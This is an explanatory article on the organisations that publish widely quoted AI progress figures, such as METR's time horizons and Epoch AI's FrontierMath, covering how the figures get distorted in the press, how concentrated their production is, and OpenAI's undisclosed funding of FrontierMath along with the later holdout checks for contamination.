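# Concentration among the publishers of headline numbers on AI progress and risk

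## The headline numbers and the organisations that publish them

Public debate about artificial intelligence (AI) relies on a few figures, such as how long a task the newest model can finish, what it scores on a very hard exam, and the year by which forecasters expect machines to match people. A figure or chart becomes a headline number once people quote it far beyond the specialists who made it. AI developers publish plenty of figures about their own models, but many of the numbers that journalists, investors and officials repeat come from about ten other organisations. Some are charities, some are companies, and one is part of a university.

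### The kinds of number

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which lets people compare AI models. For several years the usual example was MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in subjects from astronomy to law. Lee (2026) reports in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that the best model scored 43.9% on it in 2020 and a leading model scored 90.2% in 2025. That is near the highest possible score, because about 6.5% of the questions contain errors and no model can legitimately score much above 93%. Specialists call this saturation, and it is why new benchmarks keep appearing. MMLU's lead author, Dan Hendrycks, co-wrote a harder successor, Humanity's Last Exam. The best model scored 13.4% on it at its release in early 2025 and 44.7% by April 2026.

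A leaderboard is a public ranking of models by benchmark score or users' votes. On Arena, called LMArena until January 2026, a visitor types a request, two unnamed models answer it, and the visitor votes for the better answer. Arena uses the accumulated votes to rank the models.

A capability index combines a model's results on many benchmarks into one score. *A Rosetta Stone for AI benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) argues for such an index on the grounds that a bad model and an extremely bad model both score 0% on a hard test, so no single test can track progress for long. The paper's method estimates each benchmark's difficulty and each model's ability on a single scale.

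METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a research group in Berkeley, California, publishes the time horizon. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines it as the length of task, measured by how long a human expert takes, at which a model is predicted to succeed with a stated probability, usually 50%. METR estimates it from a curve fitted to results on more than a hundred tasks, nearly all of them in software. A two-hour horizon therefore describes how hard a task the model can manage, not how long the model runs. Models are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

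A forecasting platform is a website where many people post probabilities for questions about the future. Each question has a rule for settling the answer, and the site combines the posts into a running estimate. An expert survey collects answers to the same questions from a chosen group of specialists, once or at intervals, and reports the median and spread. Both methods summarise opinion rather than test a model, which is easy to forget when their results appear on the same slide as a benchmark score.

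### The publishers

The table shows the main publishers as they stood in late 2026.

| Publisher | Best-known number | Legal form | How often it publishes |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR | Time horizon | US nonprofit | Irregularly, after some model releases |
| Epoch AI | Epoch Capabilities Index; scores on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics | Research nonprofit | Continuously, as it tests new models |
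| Artificial Analysis | Intelligence Index | Private company | Usually within days of a major release |
| Arena (formerly LMArena) | Ranking by users' votes | Private company | Continuously, as votes arrive |
| Stanford AI Index | A yearly report of charts on the whole field | Part of Stanford University | Once a year |
| Center for AI Safety with Scale AI | Score on Humanity's Last Exam | A nonprofit and a private company | One main question set (2025); new scores as models appear |
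| ARC Prize | Score on ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles | Nonprofit foundation | As models appear; new versions of the test at irregular intervals |
| Metaculus | Crowd forecast of when general AI will arrive | Public-benefit corporation, a company with a social purpose in its charter | Continuously |
| Forecasting Research Institute | Probabilities from panels of experts and skilled forecasters | Research nonprofit | Several times a year |
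| AI Impacts | Survey of AI researchers on the date of human-level AI and the risk of extinction | Nonprofit research project | Every few years (2016, 2022, 2023) |

An organisation can change its legal form while keeping a familiar name. Epoch AI began in 2021 as a group of volunteers who collected data on machine-learning models. Arena grew out of a project at the University of California, Berkeley. When its founders turned it into a company, LMArena said that staying neutral would "always be essential to the success of our business". A funding round that closed in January 2026 valued it at about $1.7 billion, according to *Arena (AI platform)* on Kris Yotam's wiki. METR has stayed a charity, and ProPublica's *Model Evaluation And Threat Research* lists it as a US organisation whose donors can deduct their gifts from tax.

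The last column matters because METR's chart, one of the most quoted in the field, gained no new points for almost five months in 2026, while people went on quoting it. According to its log, METR added models on six dates in the first five months of the year, the last of them 8 May. That was still the latest entry when the reference site Metavert checked the page on 6 October for its entry *METR Benchmarking*. METR needs at least one to two weeks to evaluate a model, and it warns readers not to treat its list as a complete record of the most capable ones.

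The ten rows are not necessarily ten separate measurements. Epoch AI republishes METR's time horizons alongside its own test results and lists the Stanford AI Index among its partners. The same trend reported in three places may therefore come from a single set of experiments.

### One number on its way to the reader

On 20 February 2026 METR added Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 to its chart. METR first estimated the model's 50% time horizon at about 14.5 hours, the longest it had reported.

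METR published that figure with many caveats. The tasks are self-contained, can be scored by a computer, and come from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The human times come mostly from contractors who had never seen the project, so METR suggests comparing them to those of a new hire or freelancer. It says its figures probably overstate how long a professional would need in a familiar job. A month earlier, METR (2026) published a note in which one of the original work's main authors complained that readers overstate the precision of the measurements.

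Even before journalists covered the chart, METR's March 2025 paper introducing the time horizon gave little prominence to one caveat. The researchers had also scored their tasks for "messiness", meaning features that make real work harder than a tidy test. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* points out that no model of that time had a success rate above 30% on the messier half, and argues that the graph showing this had a strong claim to be the main result. That graph would also have had far less impact. Those success rates are long out of date, but the choice of main chart still affects how people read the newer points.

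The chart then spread on social media. When it first appeared, Marcus noted in *The latest AI scaling graph* that posts about the paper made claims about tasks in general, which the paper itself did not. In February 2026, David Rein of METR wrote that when METR calls the measurement extremely noisy, "we really mean it", while another METR researcher posted a message to old college friends predicting a future that was "totally insane and chaotic". That prediction was a personal forecast, not part of the measurement, but it reached the public along with the chart.

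Sky News included both the forecast and the chart in its report five days after the release, carried by Coast FM as *AI is developing so fast it is becoming hard to measure* (2026). Sky left out the 14.5-hour figure and wrote instead that AI is getting "twice as good" roughly every seven months. That changes the meaning, because METR measured a doubling in the length of the tasks, and nobody has shown that a model that can handle a four-hour task is twice as good as one that can handle a two-hour task. The report is better further down, where it explains that the model fails as often as it succeeds and quotes METR's Joel Becker as saying, "We're increasingly nervous about the measurements that we're putting out there". But these caveats come after the first five paragraphs, and the report never explains who the humans were or how little they knew about the projects.

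On 3 March METR corrected a mistake in its curve-fitting, and the estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 fell from 14.5 hours to 12. Two days later Cotra (2026), who works at METR, used the new figure in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, but declined to take it literally and gave the 95% confidence interval as 5.3 to 66 hours. The correction spread more slowly than the original figure. On 17 March Thompson (2026), in *The Most Important Chart in AI Is Also the Most Misunderstood*, set out to clear up misreadings of the chart and remarked that a measure which becomes a meme "gains in popularity what it loses in precision". The article accurately reported that METR had announced "more than 14 hours" in February, but that figure had been out of date for two weeks.

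Some of the caveats had returned by the time the number reached people who write about policy. In the explainer *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress*, Fox draws four "policy-relevant observations" from the chart. Fox gives the corrected figure of 12 hours and warns that it is probably noisy. Fox also answers the objection that half-reliable work is of little use by pointing out that the chart for 80% success shows shorter horizons but the same exponential shape. The first observation, that progress is very fast, therefore depends on the slope of the line and hardly at all on the 12-hour figure. That seems the sounder way to use the chart, since an error in one point changes a long trend much less than it changes the headline number.

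Specialists can also omit a caveat. Epoch AI republishes the data on its page *METR Time Horizons*, which describes the figure as the longest task that a model can complete. But a model with a 12-hour horizon may well complete some longer tasks and will fail many shorter ones. METR expects it to fail half the time on tasks of around 12 hours.

In November 2026, METR's next large update also reached news headlines, this time within two days. METR released Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, on the 20th. The full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) appeared the same day, but it is a third-hand account that summarises MIT Technology Review's report on the release. Faisal (2026), *AI Can Now Finish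 a Week's Worth of Human Work*, followed on the 22nd and relied on The Information, a technology news outlet, for its central figures. Its headline omits the 50% success rate and the kind of work in question. Both articles did keep one important limit, that models still do worse than people on tasks that call for judgement. For example, METR staff had asked models to design new evaluations and found none of the results useful.

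Both articles also state that the original chart showed task length doubling every four months, while Sky and Fox say seven. Cotra, writing from inside METR, describes slightly less than two doublings a year from 2019 through 2025, which fits seven months. The shorter figures fit only the more recent models, and Faisal gives 3.6 months for the newest. Over a year, a doubling time of seven months multiplies task length by a little over three, while one of 3.6 months multiplies it by ten.

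### Four questions to ask of any such number

A figure is often credited to whoever passed it on rather than whoever produced it. Epoch AI runs some of the benchmarks on its website itself and collects other scores from outside leaderboards, where it relies on the benchmark's creators to have checked them. It labels each result with its origin, which newspapers mostly do not do.

METR takes no money from AI companies but uses free access to their models. Epoch AI does commissioned work for companies and governments, and Arena has venture investors to satisfy. These arrangements show where pressure on the people who produce the numbers could come from, though they don't make any of the numbers wrong.

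In October 2024 Anthropic reported that its newest model scored 65% on GPQA Diamond, a benchmark of difficult science questions. Epoch AI ran the same model on the same benchmark 16 times and got an average of 55%, give or take three points. It attributes the gap to differences in settings such as the wording of the prompt, which people who run benchmarks often don't report. Both scores can be honest, but a reader who sees only one can't tell from it that the other exists.

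METR (2025) planned for each of its main lines of work to feed into companies' risk management and governments' tracking of risk. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, has adopted the same kind of measure for hacking tasks. Its *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that the estimated doubling time fell from eight months to 4.7 between November 2025 and February 2026, and limits the claim to the institute's own "narrow cyber suite". How precise a number needs to be depends on who acts on it. An interval of 5 to 66 hours is good enough for a newspaper reader who wants to know the general trend, but it is no use to an official who wants a rule to take effect at 20 hours, because the model could be above or below that threshold.

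## Concentration: what it means and how much has been measured

A field is concentrated when a few actors hold most of it. Headline numbers can be concentrated in production, attention or control. Production is concentrated when few organisations make the numbers. Attention is concentrated when reporters, investors and officials keep quoting the same few numbers, however many exist. Control is concentrated when few people can decide what gets measured and published, because they own the publisher, pay for its work or grant it access to the models.

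Publishing, attention and funding are often concentrated to different degrees. Anyone with a list of questions and some computing credit can publish a benchmark, yet in February 2026 the attention went to METR's chart. Two charities with separate staff and charts may also have the same donors, which a count of publishers would not show.

### Two ways to measure it

Economists judge how concentrated a market is with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI), the sum of the squared shares:

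HHI = s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²

The index is 1 when one actor holds everything and 0.01 when a hundred actors hold 1% each. Suppose five publishers receive 40, 25, 15, 10 and 10% of the attention. The squared shares are 0.16, 0.0625, 0.0225, 0.01 and 0.01, which add up to an HHI of 0.265. Dividing 1 by the index shows that this field is about as concentrated as one with 3.8 publishers of equal size.

If one donor controlled the two largest publishers, their combined share would be 65%, the HHI would rise to 0.465, and the field would be as concentrated as one with 2.2 equal publishers. Newspaper readers wouldn't notice, because the same five names would appear as often as before. But the two shares should be added together only if the donor really has control, not if it funds both organisations and leaves them to publish what they find.

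Crediting numbers to the wrong publisher also distorts the index. If 10 of the second publisher's 25 percentage points come from charts it copied from the largest publisher, the shares by origin are 50, 15, 15, 10 and 10%, and the HHI is 0.315.

The other common measure is the Gini coefficient, familiar from statistics on income. Koch, Denton and colleagues (2021), in *Reduced, Reused and Recycled*, write it as

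G = Σᵢ Σⱼ |xᵢ − xⱼ| / (2n²x̄)

where x is each actor's amount, n the number of actors and x̄ the average amount. In words, it is the average gap between two actors, divided by twice the average amount. For the five publishers the average gap is 12 points (counting each publisher's gap of zero with itself) and the average share is 20 points, so G is 12/40, or 0.30.

The Gini is much more sensitive to small actors than the HHI. Adding 95 publishers that nobody quotes leaves the HHI at 0.265 but raises the Gini to 0.965. A very high Gini may therefore result only from including many unquoted publishers in the list.

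### Earlier counts of research datasets

The first careful counts concerned the datasets that academics use to test their methods. Koch and colleagues used data from Papers With Code, an online catalogue that links machine-learning papers to the datasets they use. They attributed each dataset to the institution of its paper's last author. More than half of the 43,140 recorded uses were of datasets from twelve institutions, and the Gini coefficient across institutions had risen above 0.80. Concentration also rose within individual research tasks, such as face recognition. The median Gini coefficient for a task was 0.60 by 2020, and they used a statistical model to estimate the rise since 2015 at 0.113.

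The trend was weaker in language research, where researchers more often built datasets for their own task instead of borrowing them. This matters here because most of today's headline numbers measure language models.

*Mapping global dynamics of benchmark creation and saturation in artificial intelligence* (Ott, Barbosa-Silva and colleagues, 2022) covers 3,765 benchmarks for vision and language. Only 51% had results from three or more points in time, so about half were never widely used. The most-used 10% of language datasets appeared in as many papers as all the other language datasets combined. In vision, the same was true of the top 5%.

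Both studies used the same catalogue, so they confirm each other less than studies using separate sources would. Ott and colleagues estimated that the catalogue held only about a third of all record-setting results. Still, a gap this wide between what people produce and what others use is unlikely to be an artifact of the catalogue.

### A count of language-model benchmarks

*Emergent evaluation hubs in a decentralizing large language model ecosystem* (Cebrian, Kito and Castro Fernandez, 2025) comes closest to measuring the present field. It compares the people who build models with the people who build benchmarks. The model data came from a Stanford catalogue and covered 418 models released up to February 2025. The benchmark data came from Evidently AI's registry of 248 benchmarks and covered the 134 whose paper, code and data were public under a permissive licence.

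They then gave each benchmark an authority score:

a = log(1 + citations) + 0.25 × log(1 + stars)

The stars are bookmarks that programmers leave on GitHub, a site for sharing code. Each benchmark's score was split equally among its authors' institutions, and an institution's authority is the sum of its shares.

By this measure, the top institution held about 31% of all authority and the next two held 9.4% and 8.3%, for a combined share of nearly 49%. More than 300 of the 424 institutions held less than 0.1% each. Three countries, the United States, China and the United Kingdom, produced 83% of the benchmarks. The largest producer of models accounted for about 17% of them. Cebrian and colleagues conclude that influence over testing is more concentrated than model-building, and they find no statistically clear trend in either.

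The figures are inconsistent. The squares of the top three shares are 0.096, 0.009 and 0.007, so the HHI must be at least 0.11, but the paper reports 0.042. With an HHI of 0.042, no institution can hold more than about 20%, since the square of any larger share would exceed the total.

A table of robustness checks adds to the problem because it starts from an HHI of 0.020. If that table describes institutions, the largest one holds at most 14%, less than the 17% for the largest model producer, and the paper's main comparison would be reversed.

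The Gini coefficient has a similar problem. The text gives 0.89 for authority across institutions, a chart gives 0.889 for benchmarks across countries, and the robustness table starts from 0.675. Two different distributions can have the same Gini by coincidence, but 0.675 and 0.89 can't both be correct for the same distribution.

The names of institutions may explain some of this. One passage says the researchers did not merge different versions of the same institution's name, and another says they did. They may have calculated the shares after merging and the HHI before, though this is only a guess. In that case both could be correct, because splitting one large institution into several lowers the index.

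The affiliations are also uncertain. Cebrian and colleagues asked a language model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, where each author worked in the year of the paper. When the model lacks that information, it may well name a famous employer, which would make the field look more concentrated than it is. Authors it could not place went into a group called "Unknown / unlisted", which ranks seventh among institutions by number of links to benchmarks and authors, while Google ranks first. Cebrian and colleagues disclose part-funding from Google.org, Google's charitable arm, and state that their funders had no role in the work.

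Even with clean data, 31% and 17% would be only loosely comparable. Every model counts once towards the 17%, however many people use it, while the 31% gives more weight to benchmarks that other people cite. Weighting models by their number of users could produce a very different figure.

The authority score has the opposite weakness, because logarithms shrink large differences. Leaving stars aside, a benchmark with 1,000 citations scores 6.9 and one with 10 citations scores 2.4, so an institution with three 10-citation benchmarks outranks an institution with one 1,000-citation benchmark. The score mostly reflects how many benchmarks an institution has written, so it is closer to a measure of production than of attention.

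Cebrian and colleagues varied the weight on stars, and the top ten stayed the same. When they adjusted for a benchmark's age, about three of the top ten dropped out in some versions. They found only three of their twenty highest-scoring benchmarks among the core tests in HELM, Stanford's collection for evaluating language models. They attribute this to HELM aiming for breadth while their score follows current interest. The small overlap also means that the score is a poor guide to which tests evaluators actually run.

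The evidence shows only that many people write benchmarks (more than 1,800 by early 2025) and that a few large companies and universities, mostly in three countries, take part in a disproportionate share of the ones other researchers cite. The 31% figure is too unreliable to quote on its own.

### The missing count

These findings don't measure which numbers the press and governments quote. The sample came from a registry of benchmarks, which doesn't include forecasts, surveys or capability indexes, so it omits much of what the public hears about AI progress. Of the organisations in the earlier table of publishers, only Stanford University is among the ten best-connected institutions in Cebrian and colleagues' network, and its AI Index is a report, not a benchmark. The Center for AI Safety appears indirectly, through Dan Hendrycks, who shares first place among individual authors.

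No published study appears to have counted how often newspapers, investors or officials quote each publisher. Baack, Buschek and Bohacek (2026) come closest in *Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Cultures of AI Model Builders*. They counted the benchmarks in developers' release announcements during 2025 and found that 63.2% were each used by only one developer. Their count covers what companies advertise, and it suggests less concentration than someone following the news would expect.

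The evidence on concentration in the press and policy is mostly testimony. *Measuring is not enough anymore*, an essay on the forum LessWrong by someone who wrote one of METR's tasks, calls the time-horizon graph the most prominent example of work on general capabilities, and also names Epoch AI and the Center for AI Safety. Reading the coverage gives the same impression, but we can't tell from an insider's list of prominent names whether METR receives 20% of the quotations or 60%.

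A proper count would not be very hard to do with a sample of articles and official documents, a rule for tracing each figure to whoever produced it, and a separate tally of whoever got the credit. It would measure only attention, because an official can quote a number often without using it to make decisions. *More than Marketing* (2024), a study of people who use benchmarks at work, found that respondents in product and policy roles often thought benchmarks inadequate for substantive decisions.

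### Why a few yardsticks win

A developer wants customers to be able to compare its score with a rival's, so it chooses the test that the rival used. This makes the test more popular and gives the next developer more reason to choose it.

Cebrian and colleagues built a simulation of this. At each of 10,000 steps a new evaluator arrives. With a small probability γ the evaluator publishes a new benchmark, and otherwise picks an existing one with a probability proportional to

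A^1.5 × e^(−βO)

A is the benchmark's popularity so far. O is a debt that grows each time someone uses the benchmark, and it represents the worry that developers have tuned their models to it. With an exponent of 1.5, a benchmark twice as popular as another attracts 2.8 times as many users if their debts are equal. β sets how strongly evaluators avoid overused benchmarks.

With no new benchmarks, one benchmark came to dominate, however large the penalty for overuse. When new ones arrived about once every 10,000 steps or more often, the HHI fell below 0.2. Raising the penalty made little difference. If the real world works this way, warning people off overused benchmarks will reduce concentration less than helping new ones to start.

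The direction of that result is easier to believe than the threshold. At one in 10,000, a whole run produces one new benchmark on average. It is hard to see how one addition could lower the HHI from near 1 to below 0.2, which would take at least six widely used tests.

Evidence from outside the simulation is also less encouraging about new entrants. Koch and colleagues found that most research communities had created more datasets than they had borrowed, but that people used the new ones less. Cebrian and colleagues themselves recorded a surge of new benchmarks from 2021 on, with no clear fall in concentration. One reason may be that people have to notice a real benchmark before they use it, a step the simulation leaves out.

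Ott and colleagues compared 20 heavily used datasets with 20 neglected ones to see what helps a dataset become widely used. Seven of the popular datasets launched with their own public leaderboard, while none of the neglected ones did. Half of the popular datasets had a first or last author from a leading university or company, compared with a fifth of the neglected ones. Being part of a competition made no visible difference. The samples are small, and the comparison can't separate the effect of a famous name from that of the better work a rich institution may be able to fund.

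Producing a headline number involves further barriers that writing a list of exam questions does not. A time horizon needs human baselines, which are records of how long people take on the same tasks. If three experts each attempt ten 12-hour tasks, the thirty results take 360 hours of skilled labour, before anyone has tested a model. As models improve, the tasks must get longer, which raises the cost of the baselines. A rival to METR would have to collect its own baselines from scratch or use METR's data, which would make it less independent of METR.

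Access is the other barrier. A newcomer without METR's free use of developers' models has to wait for public release and pay for each of the many runs that careful testing takes. Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard* warns that bugs at any stage can make results costly or invalid, so a newcomer needs experience as well as money. Koch and colleagues note that some tests need data that only a few institutions hold, such as medical records or logs from self-driving cars.

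### The case for shared yardsticks

The argument for having only a few publishers starts with the need for comparable results. If two developers report results on different tests, nobody can tell which model is better. *The emerging science of machine learning benchmarks*, from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, describes the basic recipe as training on one set of data, ranking on another and letting model builders compete, and credits it with driving progress in the field. That recipe works only if everyone takes the same test.

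Using the same test is not enough to make scores comparable, as the ten-point gap between Anthropic's and Epoch AI's scores on GPQA Diamond showed. The procedure also has to be fixed, including the wording of the prompt and the number of attempts. A single publisher can do this by running every model the same way. Ten publishers could also do it if someone got them to agree on the settings.

Shared benchmarks also save money. Good questions and human baselines are expensive, and it would be wasteful for every university and ministry to buy its own. Koch and colleagues list this among the advantages of sharing, since rich institutions pay for the data and poorer ones can take part. However, the institutions that pay also choose the questions.

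Shared measures also make long time series possible. METR can estimate a doubling time only because it has scored models from 2019 onwards on the same scale. If the measure changed every year, it would be hard to tell how fast models were improving, however good each measure was. But a fixed test becomes less useful as scores approach its ceiling. Ott and colleagues found that this happened quickly for a large fraction of benchmarks, as it did for MMLU. A long series therefore needs either a steady supply of harder tasks or a method like that of Ho and colleagues for putting old and new tests on one scale. Both give a lot of discretion to whoever maintains the series.

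Another argument for concentration is that a few well-known tests attract more scrutiny than hundreds of obscure ones. Koch and colleagues accept that some concentration is healthy because a community has to work on a benchmark for a while to learn whether it is good. Ott and colleagues suggest that fewer benchmarks with better quality control might be desirable.

Scrutiny does not always lead to correction. In July 2025 the research organisation FutureHouse reported that published research contradicted the answers to about 29% of the text-only chemistry and biology questions in Humanity's Last Exam. Baack and colleagues found that more than 60% of that year's mentions of the exam in release announcements came after the report. METR's correction of its own curve in March 2026 is a better example, since METR made the change within two weeks.

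Together, these arguments support having some common tests, with a fixed procedure and someone to maintain them, but they do not show that the same few organisations should write the tests, run them and announce the results.

### The case against

Branford and Kraft (2026) make the fullest case against the present arrangement in *The Benchmark Trap*. They first argue that benchmarks steer the field as well as measure it. A high score brings a laboratory prestige, citations and trust, so researchers work on whatever raises the score. As an example, they point to developers who chose training examples that closely resembled the problems in a popular coding test. Few people on either side would dispute that benchmarks steer research, and Ott and colleagues say much the same.

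They next argue that the tests cover a narrow part of what people want from AI, and the subject lists support this. According to Baack and colleagues, mathematics makes up 41% of Humanity's Last Exam, while the humanities and social sciences together make up 9%. GPQA Diamond is 90% chemistry and physics. METR's tasks are nearly all software.

The exclusion is easiest to see in language. Branford and Kraft write that most popular language-model benchmarks test only English, and that the better-known multilingual ones are usually translated or adapted from English originals. Good data costs money, and a developer that pays for data in a language no prominent benchmark covers gains nothing on the leaderboard. Developers therefore have less reason to buy such data, and speakers of that language get a worse model. Researchers who work on the language also get little notice for their successes,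 because no well-known benchmark measures them.

Branford and Kraft then ask whether this is unjust or merely unfortunate. They draw on the political philosopher Iris Marion Young, who distinguished five "faces" of oppression, and argue that benchmarking shows four of them. They call it exploitation when researchers everywhere work to improve scores and the companies that can deploy models at scale collect the benefit. They call it marginalisation when laboratories without much computing power stop competing, and powerlessness when skilled people can compete but have no say in the rules. They call it cultural imperialism when one group's idea of a right answer becomes everybody's "ground truth".

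They don't accuse most researchers of bad intentions. They call the result an avoidable structural injustice, meaning it arises from ordinary behaviour, but some powerful actors could change it and have not.

The steps about incentives and coverage seem well supported. The step to injustice is harder to assess because it rests on philosophical argument and examples, with little measurement of how much any group has lost. A small laboratory might be worse off without public benchmarks, since a good score on a well-known test is one of the few ways an unknown team can get attention. Branford and Kraft would reply that such a team still has to win on terms that others set. That is true, but the team might still prefer to have public benchmarks.

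Their emphasis on Western institutions as the ones who set the terms may also be out of date. Western institutions are prominent in the older data from Koch and colleagues too, but Cebrian and colleagues count China among the three leading countries, and Tsinghua and Peking universities among the ten best-connected institutions. That change may be little improvement for speakers of languages such as Bengali or Yoruba.

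This argument is hard to use against concentration as such, because an agenda can be narrow even when there are many publishers. A hundred independent organisations could each publish an English-language mathematics test, and the HHI would be 0.01. Baack and colleagues found a fragmented set of benchmarks in company announcements, yet ten of the fifteen most popular tested mathematics. More publishers would help the excluded groups only if the new ones wanted to measure something else and could afford to. Koch and colleagues argued in 2021 that rewarding people for making datasets might not be enough, and called for substantial funding for researchers at poorer institutions.

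Branford and Kraft propose evaluation that is tied to a particular place and use, is repeated regularly, and lets the people affected contest the criteria. They do not want to abolish shared tests, and they grant that "science will always need some methodological consensus and shared standards to function". For a clinic in Nairobi that needs a model to write up notes in Swahili, this kind of evaluation would be far more useful than any of the headline numbers. A government could not use it to track how fast the most capable models are improving, because that requires scoring the same tasks in the same way over several years. Such a series could include Swahili tasks, but only if the publisher that maintains it decided to add them.

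## Conflict of interest: benchmarks paid for by the companies they test

A benchmark's publisher decides what goes into it, and in several well-known cases an AI developer pays that publisher. The payment creates a conflict of interest, meaning a secondary interest, such as money or access, that could sway the publisher's judgement, whether or not it does. Similarly, a judge whose brother is a party to a case has a conflict of interest even if the ruling is fair.

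A biased publisher's scores are consistently too high or too low, and the publisher may not know it. Fraud requires someone to publish a number they know is wrong. A contract is enough to prove a conflict of interest, but to prove bias, someone without the conflict has to measure the same thing and get a different answer.

Developers have several kinds of ties to publishers. A developer that commissions a benchmark gets a say in what it covers. A developer that owns the questions can practise on them, or rerun the test privately until it gets a score it likes. A developer that buys evaluation services becomes a customer the publisher wants to keep. A developer may also own part of a publisher, and a publisher may own shares in AI companies. According to Epoch AI's *Funders*, Epoch AI keeps part of its money in AI and semiconductor stocks.

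A financial tie between a benchmark's publisher and a developer may be secret, may give that developer an advantage over its rivals, and may change a published number. These are separate findings, but evidence for one is often mistaken for evidence of another.

### FrontierMath

In November 2024, Epoch AI announced FrontierMath, a test made up of original problems written by more than 60 mathematicians. A typical problem takes a specialist several hours, and no model could solve more than about 2% of them at the time. Epoch AI kept nearly all the problems unpublished. The paper that introduced FrontierMath did not disclose that OpenAI had supported the test's creation.

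On 20 December OpenAI presented a new model, o3, with a score of 25.2% on Epoch AI's math benchmark. The same day, Epoch AI posted the fifth version of its paper, the first to thank OpenAI "for their support in creating the benchmark". The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3* reports that the thanks appeared in a footnote. Epoch AI had not yet explained who owned the problems or who could see the answers.

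In January 2025, after a LessWrong post had drawn attention to the footnote, Epoch AI disclosed in *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* that OpenAI had commissioned 300 problems and owned them. OpenAI had the questions and solutions, except for a planned set of 50 problems for which it would get only the questions. It had also contributed technical expertise. Epoch AI could test any company's models and publish the results, but it needed OpenAI's written permission to give the problems to anyone else.

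Epoch AI's contract barred it from naming OpenAI as the funder without OpenAI's permission. Epoch AI asked for permission before the November announcement but received it only ahead of the o3 launch. The contract allowed Epoch AI to tell the mathematicians that an AI company was paying, and Epoch AI admits that many of them didn't know. The mathematicians had signed agreements to keep the problems confidential, and according to the LessWrong post most of them believed that only Epoch AI would use their work. Someone who is glad to help a charity measure AI might well refuse to write test questions for OpenAI, or ask for a higher fee, so the omission mattered to the mathematicians even if it had no effect on any score. Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch AI wrote afterwards, "We should have pushed harder for the ability to be transparent".

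OpenAI had made only a verbal promise not to train its models on the problems. An OpenAI employee, quoted in a summary of the affair by Effective Altruism Forum user bruce, said that the company downloaded the problems long after it had frozen o3's training data, and looked at the results only after choosing which version of the model to announce.

Epoch AI's lead mathematician, Elliot Glazer, believed the score but would not vouch for it until Epoch AI had tested o3 on the holdout set, the problems whose solutions OpenAI did not have. Besiroglu had implied that this set already existed, but Glazer pointed out that it did not. For the time being, people outside OpenAI had to take the 25% on trust. Gary Marcus, who had objected to loose readings of METR's chart, told Fortune (2025) that the presentation of o3 was "manipulative and disgraceful", and called on OpenAI to disclose its business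 arrangements with Epoch AI.

Epoch AI has admitted that it had an undisclosed tie to OpenAI. Because OpenAI owned the problems, it could run the test in-house with settings it chose and announce the score at its own product launch, which no rival could do. This gave OpenAI an advantage even without cheating. It is harder to tell whether the arrangement also changed any scores.

### What the later tests found

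In April 2025 Epoch AI tested the version of o3 that OpenAI had released to the public, and it scored about 10%. BusinessGhana's *OpenAI’s o3 AI model scores lower* reports that the December figure of 25% was probably an upper bound, from a version that used more computing power, and that OpenAI had also published a lower score at the time. In a livestream, OpenAI's chief research officer had attributed the 25% to "aggressive test-time compute settings", meaning that the model could do an unusual amount of calculation on each problem, and had compared this internal result with the scores of products already on sale.

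Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* gives three possible reasons for the gap. OpenAI may have used better supporting software or more computing power, and it ran the model on an earlier set of 180 problems, while Epoch AI used 290. The different problems probably can't explain the whole gap. A score of 25.2% on 180 problems is about 45 correct answers, which would be roughly 15% of 290 even if o3 had failed every problem Epoch AI added later. The model had also changed, as the December version was a prerelease, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s o3*.

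None of these reasons involves training on the answers, so the drop from 25% to 10% is poor evidence of contamination, though people have often cited it as such. The conflict of interest still affected the first public score for o3. If Epoch AI alone had held the problems, that score would have come from its standard procedure and would probably have been much lower.

The holdout set allows a more direct check, because a model trained on the solutions OpenAI has should do better on those problems than on the held-out ones. Epoch AI has reported this comparison for several OpenAI models. Tiers 1 to 3 are the main set of problems, and Tier 4 is a later, harder set that OpenAI also paid for.

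| Model and problems | Solved, where OpenAI has the solutions | Solved, where it does not |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Pro, Tier 4 (two runs combined) | 3 of 28 (11%) | 5 of 20 (25%) |
| GPT-5.2 Pro, Tier 4 | 5 of 28 (18%) | 10 of 20 (50%) |
| GPT-5.4 Pro, Tier 4 | 7 of 28 (25%) | 11 of 20 (55%) |
| GPT-5.4 Pro, Tiers 1 to 3 | 52% of 237 | 42% of 53 |

On Tier 4, all three models did better on the problems OpenAI had never seen. Epoch AI's *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4* reports "no evidence of over-fitting" for GPT-5.2 Pro. On the main set, scores were higher on the problems OpenAI had seen, but Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* notes that the difference is not statistically significant.

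These results make large-scale cheating unlikely, but they could easily miss a small advantage. With only 53 held-out problems in the main set, a rough calculation gives a 95% interval from about 4 points worse to 25 points better on the problems whose solutions OpenAI has. On Tier 4, three models in a row did about twice as well on the held-out problems, which suggests that those problems are easier. An easier holdout set would hide a modest benefit from having seen the other problems. Testing models from companies that have seen neither set would address this. If Google's models show the same gap as OpenAI's, the gap reflects only a difference in difficulty.

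Mistakes in the problems probably distorted the scores more than OpenAI's involvement did. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)*, a review that ended in June 2026 found errors in 42% of the problems. Epoch AI corrected 135 problems and removed 12. All the scores in the table come from the old version. The faulty answers would help detect cheating, because a model that had memorised the solutions would tend to repeat their mistakes.

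### What OpenAI and others have bought since

In January 2025, Epoch AI promised to tell contributors about industry funding and data access before they start work, and to disclose both publicly without being asked. It has largely done so. When it announced the GPT-5.4 results, it stated how many problems and solutions OpenAI has, and it keeps a public list of the organisations that pay it.

OpenAI appears on that list three times, for funding the development of FrontierMath, a 2026 audit of its data, and a "verifier" for a newer benchmark. The audit was probably part of the review that found the errors in the answer key. If so, the company with the most at stake in the test also helped pay to correct the key, though a correct key is just as useful to its rivals.

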